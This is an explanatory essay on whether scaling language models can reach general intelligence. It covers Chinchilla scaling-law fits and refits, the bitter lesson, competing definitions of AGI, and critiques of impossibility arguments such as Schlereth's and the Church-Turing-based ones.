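# Whether scaling data and computation is enough for general intelligence, and what a theory would have to show

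## What scaling is and what it would mean to rule it out

Scaling means increasing the number of a model's parameters, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it, while keeping its design and training method the same. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, owe much of their progress to scaling. Researchers disagree about whether it can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, and OpenAI introduced one of its own models in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Many critics hold that scaling alone, with no new kind of architecture, learning rule or data source, cannot produce AGI, and some claim to have proved it. To judge these claims,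 we need to know something about how language models learn and what each critic means by "alone" and "cannot", because critics use these words very differently.

### How a language model learns to predict

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations.

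Training sets those numbers through a loop, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* The parameters start out random. The model makes a prediction, a loss function scores it, and a learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the parameters before the next round. Nobody needs to label the text, because the target is always the next word in the document, such as whatever word follows "the cat jumped on the". That is why training sets could grow to include a large part of the internet. When training ends, engineers test the model on text they held back, so that it can't score well just by memorising the training data.

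The loss of a language model on a text is an average over all the tokens, and a lower loss is better. Each token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If the probability were always one in seven, the loss would be 1.95.

Computation is the number of arithmetic operations. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

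### The Chinchilla formula of 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of parameters, data or computation. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at the laboratory DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

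L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, even to someone who knows everything about how people write. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having trained for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For model size, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. For data, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, where 1.69 is the floor. An older DeepMind model, Gopher, used about the same computation but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion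 tokens of training data, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. The formula therefore predicts that Chinchilla would do better, and in DeepMind's tests it scored more than seven percentage points higher on a broad examination of academic knowledge.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens to each parameter became a rule of thumb and overturned an earlier scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending a tenfold increase in computation mostly on size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each adjustment should be) for every run. A scaling law therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the kind of model, and a better recipe can change it.

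The constants themselves are now history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For a model of Chinchilla's size the two fits compare as follows, with the refit's constants taken to four decimals where it gives them:

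| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited training data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The original fit and the refit predict nearly the same losses, but the loss can still fall by 0.25 before reaching the floor in the original and by only 0.16 in the refit. This is because more than half of the loss that the original attributed to limited data is part of the floor in the refit. Arguments that depend on the exact height of the floor therefore rely on a part of the formula that the data constrain poorly.

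Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, reran the analysis under each reading and still got about 20 tokens per parameter. The practical advice is therefore more reliable than the individual constants. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why many fits go wrong: if every run in a study has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the two shrinking terms change together, and very different values of A and B fit the data equally well but give different predictions outside it. Of 24 published designs they screened, 13 had too little spread in that ratio to meet their standard, though the Chinchilla runs met it. Leaving out the floor distorts the fit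 even more. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for one family of models, this changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data exponent is one third and that 0.28 and 0.37 are noisy estimates of it. They derive the exponent from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. On this view, better data or a better-shaped network changes the coefficients A and B, but changing the exponents would take a different class of model. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more checking. If it holds, critics would have a principled reason to expect slow returns from scaling alone, though slow returns in loss would not establish a ceiling on ability. The formula has no term for ability, so whether lower loss brings new abilities is a separate question. Rushing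 and Gomez-Lavin therefore distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis about loss from a strong one about abilities.

### The bitter lesson

Much of the confidence in scaling rests on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that predates these formulas. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while and then stalls. Eventually a more general method using far more computation overtakes it. The lesson is bitter for the experts, whose knowledge turned out not to matter. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal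 tract, and in computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

This argument generalizes from history, so it gives some reason to bet on general methods, but no theorem supports it. It also doesn't claim that any particular design only needs to be made larger. The essay recommends search and learning, and the Go programs it describes needed both, including learning from games against themselves. Marcus, who considers the essay's thesis overstated, notes in *Game over for pure LLMs* that advocates of scaling language models readily cite it anyway.

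Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", does not now think that scaling language models is enough, and may never have thought so. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, reported in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026), he maintained that an agent must keep learning while in use. He has called large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. According to the same report, these models are both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, since they run on massive computation but take in human knowledge through their training text. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that a system can keep producing new information about a game by playing it, but that language is different. Text that a model generates for itself can teach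 it the format of a summary, but on her account the facts and the patterns of language have to keep coming from people. That seems right for facts that somebody must observe, but less convincing for mathematics or programming, where software can often check an answer and so supply a signal that no human wrote.

### What "alone" may include

The narrowest reading of "scaling alone" allows only pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a fixed body of text, as with Chinchilla. Phrases such as "pure LLMs" seem to mean something close to this.

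A wider definition of scaling includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this still counts as scaling is debatable because the learning signal has changed, but developers can scale this stage too. *CoScale-RL* (January 2026) summarises findings that reinforcement learning scales differently from pretraining. Researchers have also tended to study the two stages separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws for the later stage take the pretrained model as given, and it uses chess, where software can verify every move, to study how computation in one stage affects the other. Researchers therefore cannot use the Chinchilla formula to determine the limits of a model with a large reinforcement-learning stage.

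Developers can also scale the computation a model uses when it answers a question. The model can write out a chain of thought, intermediate steps that it then reads and builds on, or it can make many attempts at one problem. Chinchilla-type laws leave this computation out. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) observes that they suit a model that engineers train once and query once. When the budget includes repeated attempts, the best plan shifts towards training a model on far more data than the 20-to-1 rule calls for. Many developers had already gone past that ratio. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they deliberately overtrain small models because small models are cheap to run.

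The broadest interpretations of scaling also include tools, such as a web browser or a place to keep notes, and teams of agents, in which several copies of a model, or different models, divide up a task.

Leading models of 2026 use all of these. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining and reinforcement learning. It describes a model that reasons in writing, operates a computer and, inside OpenAI's coding software, keeps notes that outlast its context window. Axios adds that other models had a significant role in supervising its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists training data from the internet, private datasets and synthetic data from other models, as well as further training after pretraining. It also includes tests of several agents working together. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passes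 work to subordinate agents without being told to.

So on the strict reading these models are already more than scaling alone, and a valid proof against scaling alone would not apply to them. On the loosest reading the claim covers almost any program with a trained network inside it, and proving that none of those could ever reach AGI would take much stronger premises. Both readings are legitimate, but a proof about pretraining does not justify a conclusion about the whole industry. Even people in the industry find the line hard to draw. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, lists scaling and "paradigm shifts" as separate pathways beyond AGI, and reinforcement learning on language models could fit under either.

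### What "ruled out" may mean

The word "cannot" has at least four meanings in this debate.

Something may be logically impossible, in which case more money or better engineering won't help. For example, there is no largest prime number, and no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Something can be physically impossible, like sending a signal faster than light. Claims like this rest on laws of nature, which are as well supported as anything in science but still come from observation.

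Something may be possible in principle but infeasible with any resources people can obtain. The usual example is guessing a long encryption key by trying every combination. Whether something is infeasible depends on the date and the budget, even when the person making the claim mentions neither. By the 6ND rule, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used more than 100,000 of the specialised chips known as GPUs, Fast Company Middle East reported. Infeasibility also depends on the method, since a result that is out of reach by brute-force search may take little computation with a cleverer approach.

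Finally, people may simply not expect something to happen. The "dead end" verdict on language models is a claim of this kind. It is an expert's forecast, with reasons, and The Tech quotes the expert as saying in the same lecture that we "just have to see" whether another approach overtakes them. Forecasts can be well founded, but they rest on different evidence from proofs, and stating a forecast as an impossibility causes a good deal of confusion.

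### Guerzhoy's classification of sceptical arguments

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments into five categories by the kind of computational obstacle each alleges. He considers human-level language generation, with the Turing test (whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a human's) as one possible standard, so his categories need some adjustment before they apply to AGI.

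| Category | What the argument claims | An argument Guerzhoy places there |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program could do it, even with unlimited time and memory | Roger Penrose's appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in its direct form |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem | Jerry Fodor's argument that human-level thought requires solving the "frame problem", in general a computationally intractable one |
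| Unlearnable | An efficient program exists, but a language model could not find it from a feasible amount of data | Iris van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof that AGI is unlearnable |
| Beyond the network's capacity | No setting of the model's parameters would do it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison of language models to tables of word sequences |
| Category error | Human-level language is not a computational process at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that form alone cannot teach meaning |

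He further splits the claims of uncomputability and intractability into definite and hedged versions, because "is uncomputable" needs a proof, while "may be uncomputable" is only a conjecture. The categories also correspond only partly to the meanings of "ruled out". Uncomputability is a logical obstacle to every program, so if it held, no amount of scaling would help. Intractability and unlearnability usually concern infeasibility, and the theorems behind them tend to assume P ≠ NP, roughly the conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. Almost everyone in the field believes this conjecture, but it has not been proved. A limit on capacity rules out scaling only if it holds at every network size, since scaling makes the network bigger. There is no separate category for limits on energy, chips or money.

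Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments, once stated precisely, are claims about learnability. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, an internal account of how things behave. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so presumably some setting of the parameters would contain a world model. But it is unclear whether training on text would find that setting. Judea Pearl's argument that such systems cannot reason about interventions in the world is also a claim about learnability.

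This finding comes partly from a rule that Guerzhoy adopts in advance. He reads a critic's claim that models do not contain some mechanism as a claim about learning by default, and a claim that models cannot produce some output as a claim about capacity. Someone who thinks that a transformer of fixed depth could not run the mechanism at all would object to the first reading. The rule is still useful, because anyone who makes a claim about learnability must then say how much data is too much. But Guerzhoy says that making an argument precise does not prove it, and that most of the arguments that can be made precise are still far from a proof, often because the science of human cognition is too undeveloped to supply the premises.

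### Arguments that prove too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also rule out something known to exist. At least one premise or step must then be wrong, even if nobody can yet say which. Two checks for this error apply to every argument against scaling.

One check is that an argument against scaling must not also rule out human beings. For example, children master a language after encountering only finitely many sentences, so the fact that infinitely many rules fit those sentences cannot make learning a language impossible. Guerzhoy applies a version of this check to arguments from intractability. If producing creatures capable of human-level language is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, and the Earth produced them by physical means, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This does not quite follow, because intractability concerns how the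 computation required grows with the size of the problem, and one success on one planet, after billions of years, does not show that the general problem is easy. Still, anyone who accepts that people are physical systems but says that no physical process could produce such creatures efficiently needs to explain how the Earth produced them.

A critic can legitimately pass this check by denying that human thought is computation, as Penrose does, but that extra premise needs its own defence. The argument can also rest on a real difference between people and language models, for instance that children act on the world while models learn from text. An argument that passes may still be unsound, but the human example no longer refutes it.

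The other check is whether an argument rules out systems that already work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. An argument has a false conclusion if it implies that a trained network can only recombine what it has read and so can never contribute to a new theorem. The model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, which is evidence against any argument whose premises imply that such networks cannot cope with novelty.

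What these results refute depends on what "alone" means in the argument. Astra used reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and on ARC-AGI-3 it ran inside OpenAI's own software with two settings changed. Its results refute arguments that allow for those things and still conclude that the feats are impossible, but they are not a counterexample to a claim about pretraining alone.

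## Definitions of general intelligence and what each lets one prove

Whether anyone can rule out AGI depends on what they mean by general intelligence. Some definitions set a standard that no program can meet, so a proof of impossibility takes only a few lines. But if people also fall short of that standard, the proof doesn't show that a machine couldn't match them. Other definitions use human performance as the standard, which makes the question mostly one of measurement.

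### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions from psychology and condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess, for instance, is an environment that rewards winning. Their formula for the score of an agent π is

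Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A chess computer scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment and the machine is useless in the others.

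Equal weights would not work, since there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

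AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can do this, because no program can compute K. To know that a program is the shortest one that works, you would have to know that every shorter program fails. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones.

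So if AGI meant the maximum score on this measure, AGI would be impossible. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come as close as one likes to the score of AIXI, which is uncomputable. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, so that what happens after some step k barely affects the score. A program could therefore look up its actions in a finite table of AIXI's choices for every possible history up to step k. The proof gives no practical way to fill in this table, which would be enormous, so it doesn't establish that such an agent is feasible. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially high on the measure, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

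### Why the scores depend on a reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because an interpreter of fixed length can translate programs from one machine to another, which changes K by at most a constant. If the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors.

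Leike and Hutter show that agents that act have no such guarantee. In one of their examples, the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. A legitimate choice of weights gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. The same method can give any computable agent, even one that does nothing, a score close to the maximum. It can also give AIXI a score close to zero if AIXI uses a different reference machine from the one used to define the measure.

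Experience does not necessarily correct bad initial assumptions. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the evidence eventually outweighs its initial assumptions. But an agent that starts out convinced that any departure from its routine leads to permanent disaster will never depart from it, so it never learns whether it was right. Adding exploration improves the agent, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, but the measure still depends on the machine.

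Leike and Hutter concede that these reference machines are unnatural, but a natural one is hard to define. They report that an attempt to define one in 2010 failed, and that requiring a short translation from some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine. The exact scores are also uncomputable, so anyone using the measure must settle for estimates, such as those Legg and Veness (2011) develop in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

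### Bennett's objection to judging software alone

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) sees a broader problem behind this result. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and its success depends on its environment, including the people who judge the outcome. If f1 is the software, f2 the hardware and f3 the environment, then performance is f3(f2(f1)), and changing f2 or f3 can alter it even if f1 stays the same. Bennett calls the idea of intelligent software "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

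This is a good objection to absolute scores for software, but it does not limit what a machine can do, because any actual test fixes the hardware and the environment. A particular model running in a particular data centre, like a person, gets a definite result on a set of tasks.

Bennett also derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour and concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised". In Bennett's account, the best possible learner always chooses the least specific rule that fits its examples. But the result assumes a fixed vocabulary of things the system can represent. It also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is itself a choice about how to weight them. The bound applies to people as well as machines, since people are finite physical systems too.

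In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) grants that scaling "will eventually work" but considers it far too wasteful of data and energy, and expects AGI to combine several methods. In the previous section's terms, this is a forecast combined with a claim about feasibility.

### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the history of computer chess. Researchers once expected that a machine would need general reasoning to beat the world champion, but they got there with a program that could do nothing else. Chollet therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Its score is the average, over all tasks in a chosen range, of

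ω × θ × Σ P(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience)

where θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value placed on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and P(C) is the probability of that course. The other three quantities are amounts of information, as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are what the system already has at the start that bears on the task. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it takes in while learning. Difficulty is how much of the solution remains to be found, given the initial system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

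Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the required level on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If the first needs experience of 0.4, its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. If the second needs 0.9, its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. The first counts as twice as intelligent on this task, even though both end up equally skilled.

More training data on a task therefore cannot raise the score by itself. Chollet gives the example of a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

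Scaling could still increase intelligence in this sense. The formula lowers a system's score for using information about the task, but not for using parameters or computation, and larger models learn more from the same data. By the 2022 Chinchilla fit, a model ten times Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss on about 580 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. The 2024 refit puts the figure at about 390 billion. These figures measure efficiency at predicting familiar kinds of text, which might not carry over to learning unfamiliar skills. But if pretraining on some tasks made a model quicker to learn quite different ones, its score would rise, and the definition does not rule this out. Chollet argued in 2019 that deep learning systems generalised only locally, like the table, but allowed that their successors might do better. The ARC tests, discussed in a later section, grew out of this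 definition.

A fair comparison must also account for what people are born with. On the theory Chollet adopts, this includes expectations that objects persist and that other creatures have goals, along with a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. A child hears far less language than a model is trained on, but deciding which learns more efficiently also requires an estimate of how much evolution supplied.

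This definition shares some weaknesses with the previous one. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute exact scores, and Bennett considers both measures highly subjective. Chollet acknowledges that the value of each task is a subjective choice. He thinks general intelligence is a matter of degree within some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

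### Matching people on a stated range of tasks

The third approach is to list what people can do and test machines on it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The team includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling. Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It has ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two models:

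| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

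These models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do.

No theorem can show that this standard is beyond every physical system, because educated adults meet it or come close. A score of 100 percent means mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. But one can prove a limit on scaling alone, if that is read strictly to mean enlarging a model whose parameters stay fixed after training and which begins every session with an empty context. Nothing that happens in one session can affect the next, so the model cannot store new long-term memories and cannot score above 90 percent, however large it is.

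This proof is valid, but it stops applying after easy changes to the system, such as giving the model a file for notes. Whether that file counts as memory is a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds such as very long contexts and external search "capability contortions", which they think hide a missing ability. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. One could reply that people keep notes too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition leaves several such decisions to the evaluator, including how to treat memory, how to weight the abilities and how to combine the scores.

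According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the list also omits six of the sixteen broad abilities in a standard version of the theory, and most of the six are physical or sensory. A system could therefore score 100 without the physical skill needed to tie a shoelace.

The rule for combining scores can change the total a great deal. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models using a family of averages that raise each score to a power p, take the mean, and then take the pth root. The ordinary average has p = 1, and a lower p lets strong abilities compensate less for weak ones. With p = ½, the scores above give GPT-5 a total of 49 instead of 57 and GPT-4 a total of 15 instead of 27. As p approaches zero, both totals fall to zero, because each model scored zero on at least one ability.

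### How a change of weights can reverse a ranking

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But many comparisons are not so one-sided. Suppose that system A scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on remembering earlier conversations, while system B scores 60 and 70:

| Weight on mathematics | Weight on memory | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
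| 80% | 20% | 78 | 62 |
| 30% | 70% | 48 | 67 |

The ranking reverses when mathematics has a weight of 4/7, or about 57 percent. If the threshold for AGI were an average of 65, only A would qualify under the first set of weights and only B under the second, although neither system has changed.

A person who scores 60 on both tasks does no better than B on either, so B's average is at least as high as the person's whatever the weights. A's average is higher than the person's under the first set of weights and lower under the second.

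### The Relativity of AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds a general theory on this dependence. A claim that some agent is an AGI must, on this account, specify a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computation, memory, examples and time. Given these, the agent must satisfy nine axioms:

| Axiom | What the agent must do |
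|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set level on all but a small share δ of tasks drawn from the distribution |
| Adaptivity | Reach a set level after limited practice on a task |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks because of experience with earlier ones |
| Compositionality | Usually manage a combination of two tasks if it can do each separately, without an explosion in resources |
| Robustness | Usually lose little performance when a task changes in permitted ways |
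| Autonomy | Pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each one |
| Tool use | Perform better with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Report confidence that matches its rate of success |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break the rules, and succeed without doing so |

The first theorem is that an agent can count as an AGI under one distribution over tasks and not under another. Majumdar proves this by putting all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly. The proof is correct, and it is an extreme case of the reversal above.

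The proofs do not support some of the stronger claims. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but the theorem behind this requires a change larger than δ. If the breadth axiom tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks and the agent fails on 1 percent, any change that moves less than 4 percent of the probability leaves the agent within the limit. The proof of a similar theorem about robustness works only if the tolerance for failure is zero.

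Majumdar also argues that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide in every case whether another program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. To apply the theorem, Majumdar must assume that at least one agent satisfies the axioms, so the result cannot show that AGI is impossible. The result concerns certifying all agents, so a tester can still try one agent on a sample of tasks, or on every task if the list is finite and each task has a time limit.

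None of this prevents a machine from matching people. Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ so much, and that humans are not general in any formal sense. Both points are fair, so a comparison should specify which people and which tasks it covers. Some comparisons do not need a distribution. If a machine does at least as well as a person on every task in a family, it also does at least as well on average under every distribution over those tasks, as system B did above. Hendrycks and colleagues have already specified most of what Majumdar requires, and the rest, such as a budget, would be easy to add.

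### Universal competence and the infinite choice barrier

The remaining kind of definition requires competence at everything. Max Schlereth's 2025 "infinite choice barrier" argument starts from a familiar standard, a program that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level, but its theorem uses a "loss" that measures how far each answer is from the best possible one. The theorem states that, for a program that always gives an answer and an infinite space of problems, there is some problem on which the program's loss is at least as large as any amount one chooses. Schlereth concludes that AGI is uncomputable.

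The argument replaces "as well as a person" with "close to perfect on every problem". A single bad answer is enough to fail the second standard, and everyone has given one, so even if the theorem were true, it would exclude people as well as machines from general intelligence. So would requiring a learner to learn every conceivable task equally well, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out for all learners.

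The proof also fails. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, in general, whether another program is near-perfect on all problems, and infers that no program is near-perfect. That does not follow. It is easy to write a program that always prints zero, even though no program can decide in general whether another program does. Schlereth's theorem is also false if the loss has a maximum, since a loss that runs from 0 to 1 can never reach 2. Schlereth also assumes a space of problems too large for any program to list, but any problem that someone can write down is a finite string of symbols, and a program can list all such strings.

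Schlereth also argues that a program cannot invent new concepts, such as Einstein's relative time, because it works with a finite set of symbols. But physicists write in finite alphabets too, and they express new concepts by combining old symbols in new ways. Schlereth further argues that some quantities vary so much that their average is infinite, which makes prediction impossible. Such quantities can still have a well-defined median, and they pose the same difficulties for people as for programs.

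Schlereth responds to the comparison with people by arguing that humans can decide questions that no program can compute, although they may be wrong. But if wrong answers are allowed, a program can also decide these questions by printing "yes" to every one, and it will sometimes be right. To separate people from machines, one would have to show that people get uncomputable questions right in a way that no program could, and Schlereth gives no evidence that they do.

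## Arguments that no program could match human intelligence

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have tried to show that people can recognise mathematical truths that no program could establish. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody can ever obtain a mathematical model good enough to give a computer human intelligence. If either argument is sound, no program can match human intelligence, even with new architectures, learning rules or tools, and the debate about scaling is settled. Both arguments depend on what programs can do in general, which logicians established for calculation in the 1930s but which is still a matter of conjecture for physical systems.

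### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of a basic system of logic, whether the formula is provable. Their proofs required an exact definition of a mechanical method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), logicians call a method "effective" if it has finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper, and requires no insight. Long multiplication is an example.

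Turing replaced this informal idea with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of rules. Church's definition looked different, but Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever an effective method can. Almost all logicians accept it, although it is not an ordinary theorem, because "effective" is an informal notion. Turing also described a universal machine that can run the program of any other Turing machine, as a modern computer can if it has enough memory.

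Some tasks are impossible for any Turing machine. An infinite numbered list can contain every possible program, but there are too many real numbers for such a list. Most real numbers therefore have decimal expansions that no program can print.

The Church–Turing thesis does not settle whether minds are programs. It is about what could be worked out by a "computer", which in 1936 meant a clerk who did arithmetic by rote. People might be able to do more when they use insight, which the definition excludes.

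### Deutsch's principle about physical systems

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system buildable with finite resources. He noted that classical physics and the Turing machine do not satisfy this principle, because classical quantities vary continuously while a Turing machine works in discrete steps. He therefore introduced the universal quantum computer.

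In a column for Quanta Magazine (2015), Michael Nielsen recommended asking only that computers simulate processes to any desired accuracy, since perfect simulation is too much to expect. He also noted that quantum computers make it practical to simulate some processes that would take an ordinary computer far too long, though an ordinary computer could simulate them in principle.

If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, some program could do whatever a brain does. This is probably the best argument that AGI is possible in principle, but it depends on a conjecture about physics. Nielsen thinks physicists could deduce the principle from the laws of nature, though a complete proof would require complete laws, which nobody has. The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis doesn't support the principle, because that thesis is about what human clerks can calculate, not what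 brains or stars can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls some modern claims that share the thesis's name "very distant relatives" of the original.

Penrose thinks that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate, and that no program could therefore match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that a suitable program exists, but they mainly argue that nobody could ever obtain one even if it did.

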